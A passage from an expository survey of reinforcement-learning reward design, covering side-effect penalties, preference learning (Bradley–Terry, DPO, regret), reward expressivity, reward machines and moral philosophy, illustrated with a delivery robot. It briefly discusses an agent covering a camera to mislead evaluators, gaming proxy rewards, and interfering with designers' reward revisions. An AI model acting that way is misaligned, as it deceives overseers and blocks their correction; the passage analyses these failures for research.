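Designers might respond by adding more terms to the reward, but a badly chosen term can also do harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can reach a valuable goal, after which it spends a very long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy gives even a small reward for a state that is useful only as a step towards the goal, the agent earns the highest average proxy reward by staying at that step. Many of the signals that Silver and Sutton list, such as sales, likes and exam results, are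 also means to other goals.

### Penalties for side effects

Designers can reward only some of the things people value and tell the agent to leave everything else unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in their model, any gain in this proxy reward is an equal gain in true utility if the agent keeps every omitted attribute at its starting value and the proxy scores the remaining attributes as people would.

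The protection can limit what the robot achieves. In the example, keeping the garden at 4 uses 16 of the 20 units of resources, so the robot can't raise speed above 2 and achieves nothing. With 24 units, it could raise speed to 3 and true utility from 6 to 7.

A real agent would also need to know what to leave alone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a 2017 proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein that doesn't require designers to list these things. It penalises the agent according to how much the world would probably differ from what would be expected if the agent had never existed. This would penalise the courier for disturbing the flower bed, the strip along the wall or anything else its designers forgot. But it would also penalise the courier for leaving the parcel at the door, so the designers would have to make the penalty large enough to protect the garden but small enough that it was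 still worth making the delivery. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect such methods to remain hard to implement robustly.

People can also revise the proxy as the robot works. If the robot might waste resources, the only safe choice in the model is to switch it off at once, because it could wreck the garden for a tiny gain in speed before anyone reacts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which lowers omitted attributes only to free resources for improving the others. They prove that small improvements in the proxy then raise true utility, provided the proxy includes the attributes where extra resources currently add the most utility. At the start of the example, a unit of resources adds about four times as much utility when used for speed as when used for the garden. Rewarding speed is therefore right until both attributes reach 3.32, and designers who stop the robot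 there get the best possible result.

This gives some support to Silver and Sutton's idea of correcting the reward as people object. But the designers in the model see the true state and revise the reward quickly compared with how fast the robot changes the world. The robot also has to leave them free to revise it. Byrnes expects a sufficiently capable agent to interfere with the revisions, and an agent that covers the camera would keep the designers from knowing that the reward needs revising.

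## The case for learning the reward from preferences

A list of bad acts or of outcomes worth protecting can have gaps. But people can often tell which of two behaviours is better even when they cannot write down the rule they are using. Most passengers recognise a careful driver, for example, though few could define careful driving. Designers who learn the reward from preferences rely on this ability.

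In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated running robot to move forward on one leg without anyone writing a formula for that gait. They used about 800 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

Comparisons also avoid a weakness of ratings, which shift with the trainer's expectations. The people who trained the virtual dog praised or criticised the same detour depending on how the dog had behaved before. A trainer whose standards rise will rate everything lower, but can still rank two clips the same way side by side. She also doesn't have to decide in advance whether acts or outcomes matter, and can prefer one run because the robot kept a promise and another because the flowers survived.

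### From comparisons to a policy

The best-known form of reinforcement learning from human feedback fits a reward to people's choices between two short clips of behaviour. The clips are usually the same length, and a tie counts as half a vote for each.

To connect an evaluator's choices to scores, most designers use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

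P(A over B) = sigmoid(score A − score B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Two clips with equal scores each have a probability of 0.5. As the difference grows, the evaluator chooses the better clip more reliably.

The designers next take a reward function with adjustable settings, usually a neural network, and add up its rewards over each clip to get the clip's score. They adjust the settings to minimise

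loss = −Σ log P(preferred clip over the other clip)

where the sum runs over all recorded choices. A wrong prediction made with confidence adds far more to the loss than a hesitant one. Once they have trained a policy on the fitted function, the designers can record clips of it and repeat the process, since a better agent may do things that never appeared in the first clips.

Suppose an evaluator compares whole runs of the courier and scores each by its return as she understands it. If she sees everything, she scores the road at 6 and the flower bed at 0, so she prefers the road with probability sigmoid(6) = 0.998. If she sees only the garden camera's footage and trusts the dark picture, she scores the covered-camera route at 7 and prefers it to the road with probability sigmoid(1) = 0.73. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because it only makes the fitted function more likely to put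 the covered-camera route 1 point above the road.

Developers of language models can skip the separate reward function by using direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. They start from a common training goal, a high reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀. The policy π that best achieves this goal satisfies

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + c(x)

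where x is the prompt, y is the response, β is the strength of the penalty, and c(x) is the same for every response to that prompt. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry model makes c(x) cancel, which leaves

P(A over B) = sigmoid(β log[π(A|x) / π₀(A|x)] − β log[π(B|x) / π₀(B|x)])

Developers can therefore adjust the language model itself until the recorded choices become likely, without fitting a reward function or running reinforcement learning. They still assume that the Bradley–Terry model describes how people choose, and an evaluator's mistakes still end up in the policy.

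### Comparing actions, states or trajectories

Designers who learn a reward from preferences still have to decide what people compare. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth et al., 2017) distinguishes preferences between actions, states and trajectories.

An evaluator gives an action preference by comparing two actions in the same state, such as turning onto the road or into the flower bed. She has to foresee where each one leads, and the designers need to know whether she is judging its immediate or its long-term merit. She gives a state preference by comparing two situations, such as a parcel at the door with the flowers standing or with the flowers crushed. If the run isn't over, she still has to consider what could happen next.

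Trajectory preferences are the easiest for the evaluator to give, because she can watch what happened instead of predicting it. But the learning algorithm has to work out which steps made one run better. If she rejects a run through the flower bed, she may have objected to entering the bed, to the broken stems or to both, and a single choice doesn't reveal which. The designers can find out by showing her a run in which the courier enters the bed and breaks nothing. But if their reward function takes only the final state as input, it can't represent an objection to entering the bed itself, however many comparisons they collect.

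### What a choice reveals

Unlike a full run, a short clip ends before all the consequences of its actions are visible, so designers need an account of how people score it.

The usual assumption is that they add up the rewards within it, which gives the partial return:

Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how far the agent fell short of the best available decisions. They call this shortfall regret:

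Σ [V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)]

V\*(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent always acts optimally, and Q\*(s, a) is the expected return if it first takes action a and then acts optimally. A clip in which every decision is optimal has a regret of 0, and people tend to prefer the clip with less regret.

On a third account, from Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice between Partial Trajectories*, people add the future return they expect from the clip's last state, s_T:

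Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(s_T)

Here V stands for the evaluator's own expectations, which may be wrong.

Three two-step clips of the courier show how these accounts differ. The first two begin with the courier 4 steps from the door by road. It drives 2 steps towards the door in the first clip and 2 steps away from it in the second. The third clip begins halfway along the road and ends with the delivery. In this example, the evaluator's expectations are correct.

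| Clip | Partial return | Regret | Return plus expected future value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of the road | −2 | 0 | −2 + 8 = 6 |
| Two steps the wrong way | −2 | 4 | −2 + 4 = 2 |
| Second half, with delivery | 8 | 0 | 8 + 0 = 8 |

If people choose by partial return, they are indifferent between driving towards the door and driving away from it, which is hard to believe. If they choose by regret, or by adding expected future value to partial return, they prefer driving towards it with probability sigmoid(4) = 0.98. When comparing the two halves of the road, someone who judges by regret has no preference, because every decision in both clips was right. But someone who adds expected future value prefers the half with the delivery with probability sigmoid(2) = 0.88.

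Partial return and regret also differ when luck affects the result. Someone who wins the lottery has a high partial return, but buying the ticket still has positive regret if it was a bad bet. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the result, depending on their training and how the question is asked.

To see which account fits real choices better, they recruited people online and taught them a delivery game on a grid of 100 cells, with rewards expressed in dollars. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Assigning probability 0.5 to every choice gives an average loss of 0.69. The partial return model reduced the loss to 0.62, and the regret model reduced it to 0.57. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to choose the clip in which the vehicle's prospects had improved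 more.

Regret fits people's choices better, but neither account predicts individual choices well. Regret's loss is equivalent to giving the choice a person actually made a probability of about 0.57, compared with about 0.54 for the other account. Both accounts led to near-optimal policies when the researchers trained on about 180 preferences or more, and regret's advantage was clearest in sets of 18 to 90. Nothing in the game was random, so we can't tell from the data whether people judge the decision itself or a result that was partly luck.

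Marklund and Van Roy object that someone who judges by regret must know the best decisions, while one reason for building AI systems is to make decisions that people can't make well. Suppose an evaluator wrongly believes that a gate in the garden wall leads straight to the door, so she prefers clips in which the courier heads for the wall. If the designers assume she judges by regret and knows the garden, they can explain her preference only by supposing that she values being at the wall. If they instead fit a reward r and a separate function V for her expectations, V accounts for her mistake and r still rewards the delivery.

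Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works under two main assumptions: some reward function expresses her preferences between endless futures, and she prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines following it. If r and V together match all her preferences between clips, then r ranks futures as she does. The proof also requires that the effects of a clip eventually fade in the future she imagines, which is doubtful for irreversible harm.

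They tested the method only on two simulated people, who both wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a small grid. One falsely believed that the robot could leave through one edge and reappear at the opposite one. The method recovered the same reward from both, but needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to do so accurately, about eight times as many as the delivery study collected.

The method wouldn't help with the covered camera, because the evaluator who sees a dark picture is wrong about what happened during the clip. V can account only for false expectations about what happens after it.

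### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Most systems that learn from preferences assume partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, ask what these systems learn if people actually choose by regret. Both accounts compare two sums of numbers, one number per step, so the same fitting procedure works for either. If people choose by regret, the numbers it finds are estimates of the optimal advantage:

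A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

This advantage measures an action against the best one available, whereas the advantage in COACH measured it against the agent's usual behaviour. The best action in each state has an advantage of 0, and every worse action has a negative advantage. For the courier, a step along the road has an advantage of 0, waiting has −1, and a step backwards has −2, because the courier also needs another step to get back.

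Using these numbers as rewards does no harm if the designers learn them exactly. The highest possible total is 0, and the agent reaches it only by choosing a best action every time, so the courier takes the road. The courier may even learn faster, since each number already reflects the action's long-term consequences.

Comparisons between clips of equal length don't determine the absolute level of the rewards. Adding 1.5 to the reward for every step changes both clips' totals by the same amount, so the new rewards fit the choices equally well. A step along the road now scores 1.5 and waiting scores 0.5. Driving to the door earns the courier 6 points and ends the run, while waiting earns 0.5 at each step indefinitely, so an agent that maximises its total reward will never deliver the parcel.

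An error in the other direction makes the agent favor shorter routes. If the fit subtracts more than 3 from the reward for every step, the 2-step route through the flower bed scores higher than the 4-step route along the road.

Knox and colleagues predicted when such errors would matter by looking at loops, stretches of behaviour that return the agent to the same state. If some loop has a positive total reward, the agent avoids finishing, and if every loop has a negative total, it finishes. Either behaviour does harm only when it is wrong for the task. They compared agents that maximised the total with agents that took the action with the highest estimated advantage in each state. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs on small grids, and Knox and colleagues correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of those. The preferences were simulated and followed the regret account,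 so the experiment tests the consequences of the mistake, not how often it occurs with real people.

Taking the action with the highest estimated advantage avoids the problem, because adding the same constant to every action's estimate doesn't change which is highest. Designers who don't want to commit to the regret account can instead extend finished clips with steps fixed at 0. In the experiments, this moved the best score in each state closer to 0 but did not bring it all the way there.

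Knox and colleagues also use the distinction to explain a puzzling feature of chatbot training. Evaluators compare single responses, and developers train the model to maximise the score of each response as if the conversation ended there. Ignoring later turns would need a justification if the score were a reward, but an advantage already accounts for them, so choosing the highest-scoring response would be correct. The training procedure is the same either way, but if the score is an advantage, a chatbot's preference-learned reward is an action-level score, much like the ratings that Christiano wanted from Hugh.

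### Objections to relying on preferences

Someone comparing two clips may prefer one today and the other tomorrow, especially if they are about equally good. The Bradley–Terry model allows for this, and random errors average out over many comparisons, but errors with a common cause don't. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues cite evidence that people change their answers when they believe they are training a system, and that raters interpret principles like "harmless" differently. They suggest treating such judgements as survey answers, which depend partly on how the survey is designed.

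Designers can use this dependence to bring people's choices closer to the account they are assuming. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested several ways to do this in a similar delivery game. When they showed people each clip's partial return or regret, with about 40 people in each group, choices followed the displayed measure more closely. However, designers can only display these numbers if they already know the reward. The researchers also trained groups of 10 to judge by one account or the other, and both kinds of training worked in the game used for practice. In a new game, only training in partial return significantly changed people's choices. The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret had tired people out.

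Changing the question is much easier. In groups of 9, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" rather than which path people preferred moved choices slightly towards partial return. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect on how well regret predicted choices. In a version of the game with random teleportation, a question designed to make people consider expected future return significantly moved choices towards regret. The groups are too small to settle which wording is best, but the results show that a designer can influence the answers without intending to.

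A second objection is that a preference doesn't reveal the reason behind it. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she doesn't want the flu. A utility function can assign values to being vaccinated and to being free of flu, but it can't record that she wants the first for the sake of the second. An AI system that watches her choose the vaccine might conclude that she finds vaccination rewarding in itself. The paper is about systems that infer rewards from behaviour, but rewards fitted to comparisons also leave out the reasons. An evaluator who always prefers the courier to avoid the flower bed may want to protect the flowers or may object to trespassing. In winter, when the bed is empty, only the objection to trespassing is a reason to avoid it.

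He replies that an AI system can infer some values from others. An outcome's value to a person is its worth in itself plus the difference it makes to other things they care about. Suppose Miriam would give up 10 points to avoid the flu and believes that the vaccine lowers her risk from 30 percent to 10 percent. Vaccination is then worth 10 × 0.2 = 2 points to her, and it would be worth nothing if she were already immune. The same reasoning can cover outcomes that nobody has ever expressed a preference about. For example, de Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom.

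No experiment supports the proposal, and it requires the system to model people's beliefs as well as their values. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what the system should do when a value rests on a false belief. His example is someone who wants to smoke only because they think it is harmless.

Finally, people disagree with one another. If 60 percent of a street's residents firmly prefer one route and the rest firmly prefer another, a single reward fitted to all their choices scores the first route about 0.4 points higher. The gap would be the same if every resident slightly preferred the first route. The reward therefore doesn't show that the residents disagree, and the courier trained on it always takes the majority's route.

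*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) represents the disagreement explicitly by learning a separate reward for each value, such as safety or comfort. People say which of two runs better respects each value and which run they prefer overall. The algorithm assumes that people roughly agree on what the values mean but weigh them differently. It sorts people into groups, then learns a set of weights and trains a policy for each group. It fits the rewards and the weights using the Bradley–Terry model.

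In a simulated firefighting task, the learned weights reproduced 96.8 percent of the agents' preferences in new comparisons, compared with 92.2 percent for an earlier method. In a driving task, the figures were 90.8 and 89.0 percent. The agents were also simulated, and the researchers designed them to weigh shared values the way the algorithm assumes, so real people would be a harder test. Separate policies also suit personal assistants better than a courier that serves a whole street, where someone still has to choose between the groups.

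The weighted sum also limits which values the method can learn. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of sum for individual agents in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and describe their approach as consequentialist. A large enough gain in the other values would outweigh honesty even if honesty had a very large weight, just as it would outweigh a fixed penalty for lying.

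## Which values each kind of reward can express

Other values besides an absolute ban on lying are hard to turn into a reward. To find them, we assume for now that the designers know exactly what they want and that nothing can fool the sensors. A reward then expresses the designers' values if it ranks the agent's policies as they would.

### Converting outcome rewards into action rewards

In a fixed environment, designers can turn any reward on outcomes into a reward on actions without changing how the policies rank. Suppose a narrow path runs beside the flower bed, and the courier crushes flowers on one in four trips along the path. The designers could subtract 8 points each time the courier crushes flowers, or 2 points each time it takes the path. Either way, the courier loses an average of 2 points per trip along the path.

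In general, the action reward is the average of the outcome reward over the possible next states:

R(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′)] = Σ P(s′ | s, a) R(s, a, s′)

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. If a policy takes action a in state s with frequency m(s, a), its occupancy measure, it moves from s to s′ through a with frequency m(s, a) P(s′ | s, a), so its value is

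J(π) = Σ m(s, a) P(s′ | s, a) R(s, a, s′) = Σ m(s, a) R(s, a)

Every policy keeps exactly the same value when a designer moves from rewarding next states to rewarding actions, so the designer can still express the same rankings of policies. This holds as long as the environment stays the same. If the gardener widens the path, for example, a penalty of 2 is too high.

The two rewards still differ in what the designers need to know. To set the action penalty at 2, they have to know that one trip in four does damage, whereas an agent trained on the outcome penalty learns this from experience. The rewards also score individual trips differently. A trip along the path that happens to do no damage loses 2 points under the action penalty and none under the outcome penalty. This matters to anyone who thinks a careless driver who does damage deserves a worse score than an equally careless driver who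 doesn't.

### Putting the past into the state

Values about actions are harder to express with a reward that depends only on the resulting state. Suppose a courier can ring the bell before opening a garden gate, or open it without ringing. If nobody is home, both actions lead to the same state, with the gate open and the courier in front of it. The reward must then be the same for both, even if the designers think ringing first is a matter of respect.

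The designers can solve this by making the courier's last action part of the state. "The gate is open and the courier didn't ring" is then a different state from "the gate is open and the courier rang", and they can penalise the first. But a photograph of the garden no longer shows which state the world is in, so someone has to watch what the courier does instead of checking only the result.

The agent also has more to learn. If the garden has 100 states and the courier has 5 actions, recording the last action produces up to 500 states. If the penalty also depends on where the courier acted, the state must include the previous state, which makes up to 50,000 states. Recording the whole history adds far more, because 10 steps allow almost 10 million sequences of actions. Abel and colleagues give this growth as a reason to doubt that rewards on whole histories are a reasonable target for learning.

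### Why no Markov reward expresses equal treatment

Abel and colleagues ask what designers can express without redefining the state if they use a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. In the three kinds of task they consider, a designer specifies a set of acceptable policies, ranks policies, or ranks trajectories. The rankings can leave some pairs uncompared. One trajectory-based task is to reach the goal safely in under 30 steps, or else to reach a halfway point in under 20.

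A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if all the policies in the set have the same value from the starting state and every other policy has a lower value. Abel and colleagues prove that each kind of task includes some that no Markov reward can express. Their simplest proof uses only two states and two actions.

In a courier version, the robot visits two houses in the same order whatever it does. At each house, it either rings the bell or leaves the parcel silently. Let x₁ and x₂ be the amounts that ringing and leaving silently, respectively, add to a policy's value at the first house, and let y₁ and y₂ be the corresponding amounts at the second.

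| Policy | Value |
|---|---|
| Ring at both houses | x₁ + y₁ |
| Silent at both houses | x₂ + y₂ |
| Ring only at the first | x₁ + y₂ |
| Ring only at the second | x₂ + y₁ |

The first two values have the same sum as the last two, x₁ + x₂ + y₁ + y₂. Suppose that both policies that treat the houses differently are optimal, with value V. Their values add up to 2V, so the values of the other two policies do too. Neither of those can exceed V, the highest value, so both must equal V. Any reward that makes the two unequal policies optimal therefore makes all four optimal.

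The same argument, with the roles exchanged, applies to equal treatment, a familiar human value. Suppose the designers don't mind whether the courier rings, as long as it treats both households alike. Any reward that makes ringing at both houses and silence at both optimal also makes ringing at only one optimal. A reward of 1 for each ring doesn't help, because silence at both houses earns 0 and ringing at only one earns 1. Rewarding next states instead of actions doesn't help either, since the conversion above turns any such reward into one on actions. Abel and colleagues add that no other choice of transitions or discount factor would let a reward express the two-state task.

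The other example has the same structure. A robot on a grid must always move in the same direction, and any of the four directions will do. Whether a move is right in one place depends on how the robot moves in other places. A Markov reward can't express this because it scores each place separately.

The designers could reward ringing at every house. That gives them one acceptable policy, which may be all they need. But if training stops before the courier reaches the best policy, ringing at one house will score higher than silence at both, which is the opposite of what they want. Alternatively, they could record what the courier did at the previous house and subtract a point when it acts differently at the next. This expresses equal treatment exactly and only increases the number of states from two to four.

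A reward can express some values only partly. Suppose the designers accept every policy except staying silent at both houses. A reward of 1 per ring gives a total of 2 for ringing at both houses, 1 for ringing at only one, and 0 for silence at both, so the unacceptable policy ranks last. But no reward can make the three acceptable policies equally good without making silence at both houses just as good. Any reward that ranks the unacceptable policy last must therefore favor some acceptable policies over others, even though the designers have no such preference.

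Learning the reward from people's choices doesn't avoid the problem. An evaluator might always prefer runs in which the courier treats both houses alike. If she compares each equal run with each unequal run equally often, her choices count for and against ringing at each house equally often. A reward that scores each step separately, fitted with the Bradley–Terry model, then gives ringing and silence the same score. It assigns each of her choices a probability of 0.5, even though she always prefers the equal run. A model that scores the whole run could learn her preference.

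Abel and colleagues also tested how common such failures are. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some sets had no suitable Markov reward, and the share of such sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets may not resemble what people value, so designers can't infer from this experiment how often they will meet the problem.

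When a suitable reward exists, designers can find it efficiently. A policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards, so each requirement that one policy beat another is a linear inequality, and the standard method of linear programming can solve these inequalities together. Abel and colleagues used this method on a small grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent sometimes slips sideways. They accepted only two policies, both extremely cautious near the fire. Agents trained with the computed reward quickly learned one of these policies. Agents trained with the usual outcome reward, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, behaved slightly differently.

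### Reward machines and temporal logic

Many duties depend on only a few facts about the past. Leaving silently, for instance, breaks a promise only if the courier promised to ring. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte and Klassen, 2020) describes a way to record only the facts that matter. A reward machine has a finite number of memory states, and two are enough to record whether the courier promised. Each step in the world can move the machine from one memory state to another, and each such move determines which reward applies.

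| Memory | What the courier does | Reward | New memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | Promises to ring | 0 | Promise open |
| No promise | Leaves without ringing | 0 | No promise |
| Promise open | Rings | 0 | No promise |
| Promise open | Leaves without ringing | −8 | No promise |

The agent loses 8 points for an action in one case and none for the same action in the other. If the designers add the machine's memory to the state of the world, the reward is Markov again, and the number of states only doubles, however long the run lasts. Toro Icarte and Klassen also show the agent how the machine works, which most reinforcement learning methods don't do. The agent can then split the task into parts, or work out what reward an experience would have earned if the machine's memory had been different. In their experiments, this helped agents learn from less experience and find better policies.

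A reward machine can express sequences, loops and conditions, but its memory is finite. It can track up to ten open promises if the designers give it enough memory states, but it can't track an unlimited number.

Linear temporal logic is another way to write rules about history. It combines statements about single steps with the words "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". The promise becomes

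always (promise → (not leave until ring))

A run satisfies the formula if, after every promise, the courier stays until it has rung. A policy's score is the probability that its run satisfies the formula.

This logic can express an absolute prohibition, such as "always stay out of the flower bed". A courier that works forever and has a one-in-a-million chance of entering the bed each day is practically certain to enter eventually, so it scores 0, while a courier that never enters scores 1. With a discounted penalty of 8 points, the first courier would lose almost nothing. But the rule also gives 0 to a courier that drives through the flowers every morning, so it provides no reason to prefer the one that rarely enters.

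### Comparing 17 ways to state an objective

Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways to state an objective, including Markov rewards, reward machines and temporal logic. One way is at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They compare whole rankings because training often fails to find the best policy, and the ranking of the other policies then matters. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, they prove whether the first is at least as expressive as the second.

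Five of the methods can each express a ranking that none of the other four can. The table illustrates them with invented examples.

| Method | How it scores a policy | A value it suits | A limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward machine | Rewards that depend on a finite memory | Keep promises | A tiny change in the policy can only change the score slightly |
| Linear temporal logic | Probability that a rule holds | Never enter the bed | Each run either passes or fails |
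| Limit average reward | Average reward per step in the very long run | Good settled habits | Ignores harm that happens once and leaves no trace |
| Regularised reinforcement learning | Markov reward minus a term that depends on the action probabilities | Decide by a fair coin toss | Still scores each state separately |
| Outer nonlinear Markov reward | A function applied to the policy's average return | Be on time in at least 95 percent of runs, with no credit for more | Policies with the same average return get the same score |

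The coin toss shows why some of these additions are necessary. Suppose two residents have equal claims to the last delivery of the day, and the courier serves the first with probability p. A Markov reward gives this policy the value pR₁ + (1 − p)R₂, where R₁ and R₂ are the rewards for serving the first and second resident. This value is linear in p, so either always serving the same resident is best or every p is equally good, and a fair toss can never be strictly best. Regularised reinforcement learning can make the fair toss strictly best by subtracting a term that grows as p moves away from 0.5.

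Even more expressive methods exist, but they are impractical. A designer could rank every policy directly, but 100 states and 5 actions allow nearly 10⁷⁰ deterministic policies alone. Another method combines the average returns of many reward functions. To reach its full expressive power, it may need a reward function for every combination of state, action and next state, or 50,000 in this example. Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the most expressive methods is tractable in general, though they didn't measure how hard each one is to optimise. They also consider only policies that depend on the current state, which excludes agents that remember what they did earlier.

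Whether designers need this extra power depends partly on which values are reasonable. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences between gambles over a finite set of outcomes can be represented as maximising an average score exactly when they satisfy four axioms of rationality. If each outcome is a whole trajectory, someone who strictly prefers the fair toss to both certain results violates the axioms. Subramani and colleagues leave open whether such objectives are unreasonable or the axioms are too strict, though many people would defend the toss in the case of the two residents.

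### Restating duties as rankings of outcomes

Consequentializing, a method in moral philosophy, is similar to putting the past into the state. In *Consequentializing Moral Theories*, Portmore (2007) ranks outcomes by the factors that determine whether an act is right under a given moral theory. If breaking a promise is wrong, an outcome that includes a broken promise ranks lower. Portmore argues that this works for any plausible moral theory. If he is right, a designer who rewards outcomes can respect any duty, provided the outcome includes the act itself.

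The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Consequentializing* gives a case where the simple version fails. Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. Two broken promises are worse than one, so under a ranking that everyone shares, Abe should break his. Most people think he should keep it. Defenders of consequentializing usually respond that Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he should rank outcomes differently from a bystander.

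Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, replies that this gives up the central idea of consequentialism, that there is one thing, the good, which everyone ought to maximise. He defines a consequentialist theory as one with a single complete ranking of possible worlds, in which an act is right exactly when no available alternative has a better outcome. He then proves that such a theory must meet three conditions:

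- The same options are right whoever is choosing, which rules out Abe's special responsibility.
- Some option is always right. A theory that forbids breaking any promise fails this if someone has made two promises that can't both be kept.
- If one option is right and another is wrong when both are available, the second is never right while the first is available.

The last condition excludes theories on which an act only has to be good enough. On one such theory, an act is right if it produces at least 80 percent of the well-being that each alternative would. If three options produce 100, 80 and 120, the threshold is 96, so the option worth 100 is right and the one worth 80 is wrong. If the third option produces 60 instead of 120, the threshold falls to 80 and the first two options are both right. No fixed ranking of outcomes gives both verdicts.

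Others think Brown concedes too much to the usual picture. Dougherty (2011) argues in *Agent-neutral deontology* that some versions of deontology don't require each person to have a special concern with their own acts. Howard argues in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* that values shared by everyone are logically consistent with constraints like Abe's. Some philosophers also deny that a person can ever have only wrong options, and Brown is inclined to agree.

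Abe's case is less of a problem for designers than for philosophers, because a reward function usually belongs to one agent. Designers can subtract 8 for each promise the courier breaks and nothing for promises broken by others. But the courier will then break one promise today if this saves it from breaking two next week, since losing 8 is better than losing 16. Many people would object to that as well. James Dreier, whom Brown quotes, suggests that a theory with an absolute ban should rank options first by promise-breaking and use other considerations only to decide between options that tie. Subramani and colleagues prove that some rankings with this kind of strict priority can't be represented by giving each policy a single number, so designers may need a hard constraint instead.

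Another objection is that the ranking gives the right verdicts but doesn't explain them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross argued that if broken promises are bad, it is only because breaking promises is wrong. Consequentialists reply that reasons for acting come from reasons for preferring one outcome to another. The philosopher Seth Lazar avoids this dispute because he doesn't claim that rankings explain duties. He restates duties as rankings only to apply decision theory when the facts are uncertain.

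Designers of rewards can take the same position, since they need the agent to act rightly and may not care why an act is right. However, *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (Schroeder, 2017) advises caution about models in decision theory and economics that represent other moral theories in this form. The reason behind a duty matters when someone has to apply it to a new case. Suppose the courier has promised to ring but finds a note on the door saying that a baby is asleep. It can't tell from a penalty of 8 for not ringing that the resident would now prefer silence.

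## Which rewards still work when the environment changes

Suppose the gardener replaces the flower bed with grass. The short route no longer does any harm, so its true return rises to 10 − 2 = 8, while the road's stays at 6. If the designers retrain the courier with a penalty for crushed flowers, it takes the short route because there are no flowers to crush. But if they retrain it with the old penalty for entering the bed, and its map still marks that ground as the bed, the short route scores 0 and the courier takes the road.

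The two penalties matched on both routes while the flowers were in the bed. An action reward that matches an outcome reward depends on facts about the environment, such as whether driving into the bed crushes flowers, so someone has to recalculate it when those facts change. Leaving the old penalty in place can also lead to something worse than a detour. If the gardener moves the flowers to a lawn that the courier likes to cut across, that penalty won't protect them.

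### Potential-based shaping

A reward can also depend on the environment in a less visible way. The small rewards for progress that designers add in reward shaping can change what the agent learns to do, as they did for the CoastRunners boat. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. The designers give every state a number, its potential Φ(s), and add this to the reward for each step:

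F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

An agent gains potential when it moves towards the goal and loses it when it moves back, so without discounting it earns nothing extra by going in circles. Klassen's lecture slides on the paper (2016) describe a 1998 experiment that lacked this safeguard. Its designers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't punish it for riding away, and the cyclist rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

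Shaping of this form never changes which policies are optimal, whatever potentials the designers choose. It lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount:

Q\*\_shaped(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s)

The best action therefore stays the same. Ng and colleagues also prove that any other change to the reward, except multiplying it by a positive number, may make the agent's behaviour worse unless the designers know more about the environment.

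*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) uses a three-state example to show how shaping can mislead an agent after the environment changes. In a courier version, a robot travels back and forth between a depot and two houses. Turning left takes it to house A, where the residents welcome its visits, and turning right takes it to house B, where the residents don't. The true reward is 1 at house A, −1 at house B and 0 at the depot. Each state's potential equals its true reward, and there is no discounting.

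| Step | True reward | Shaping term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, from the depot to house A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| From house A back to the depot | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Right, from the depot to house B | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| From house B back to the depot | −1 | 1 | 0 |

With or without shaping, a round trip to house A earns 1 and a round trip to house B earns −1, so the courier learns to turn left, toward house A. If the designers store these totals as scores for actions, the courier earns 1 for turning left at the depot and −1 for turning right. When a new road layout swaps the two streets, the courier still earns 1 for turning left, so it visits house B on every trip.

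The shaping formula still works if the designers recalculate the term from the house the courier actually reaches. Turning left then earns −1, so the courier turns right. The stored score misleads because it assumes the old destination. The optimal advantage, which a designer can mistake for a reward, has the same weakness because it scores each action by how good it was in the old environment.

### Two theorems on state-only rewards

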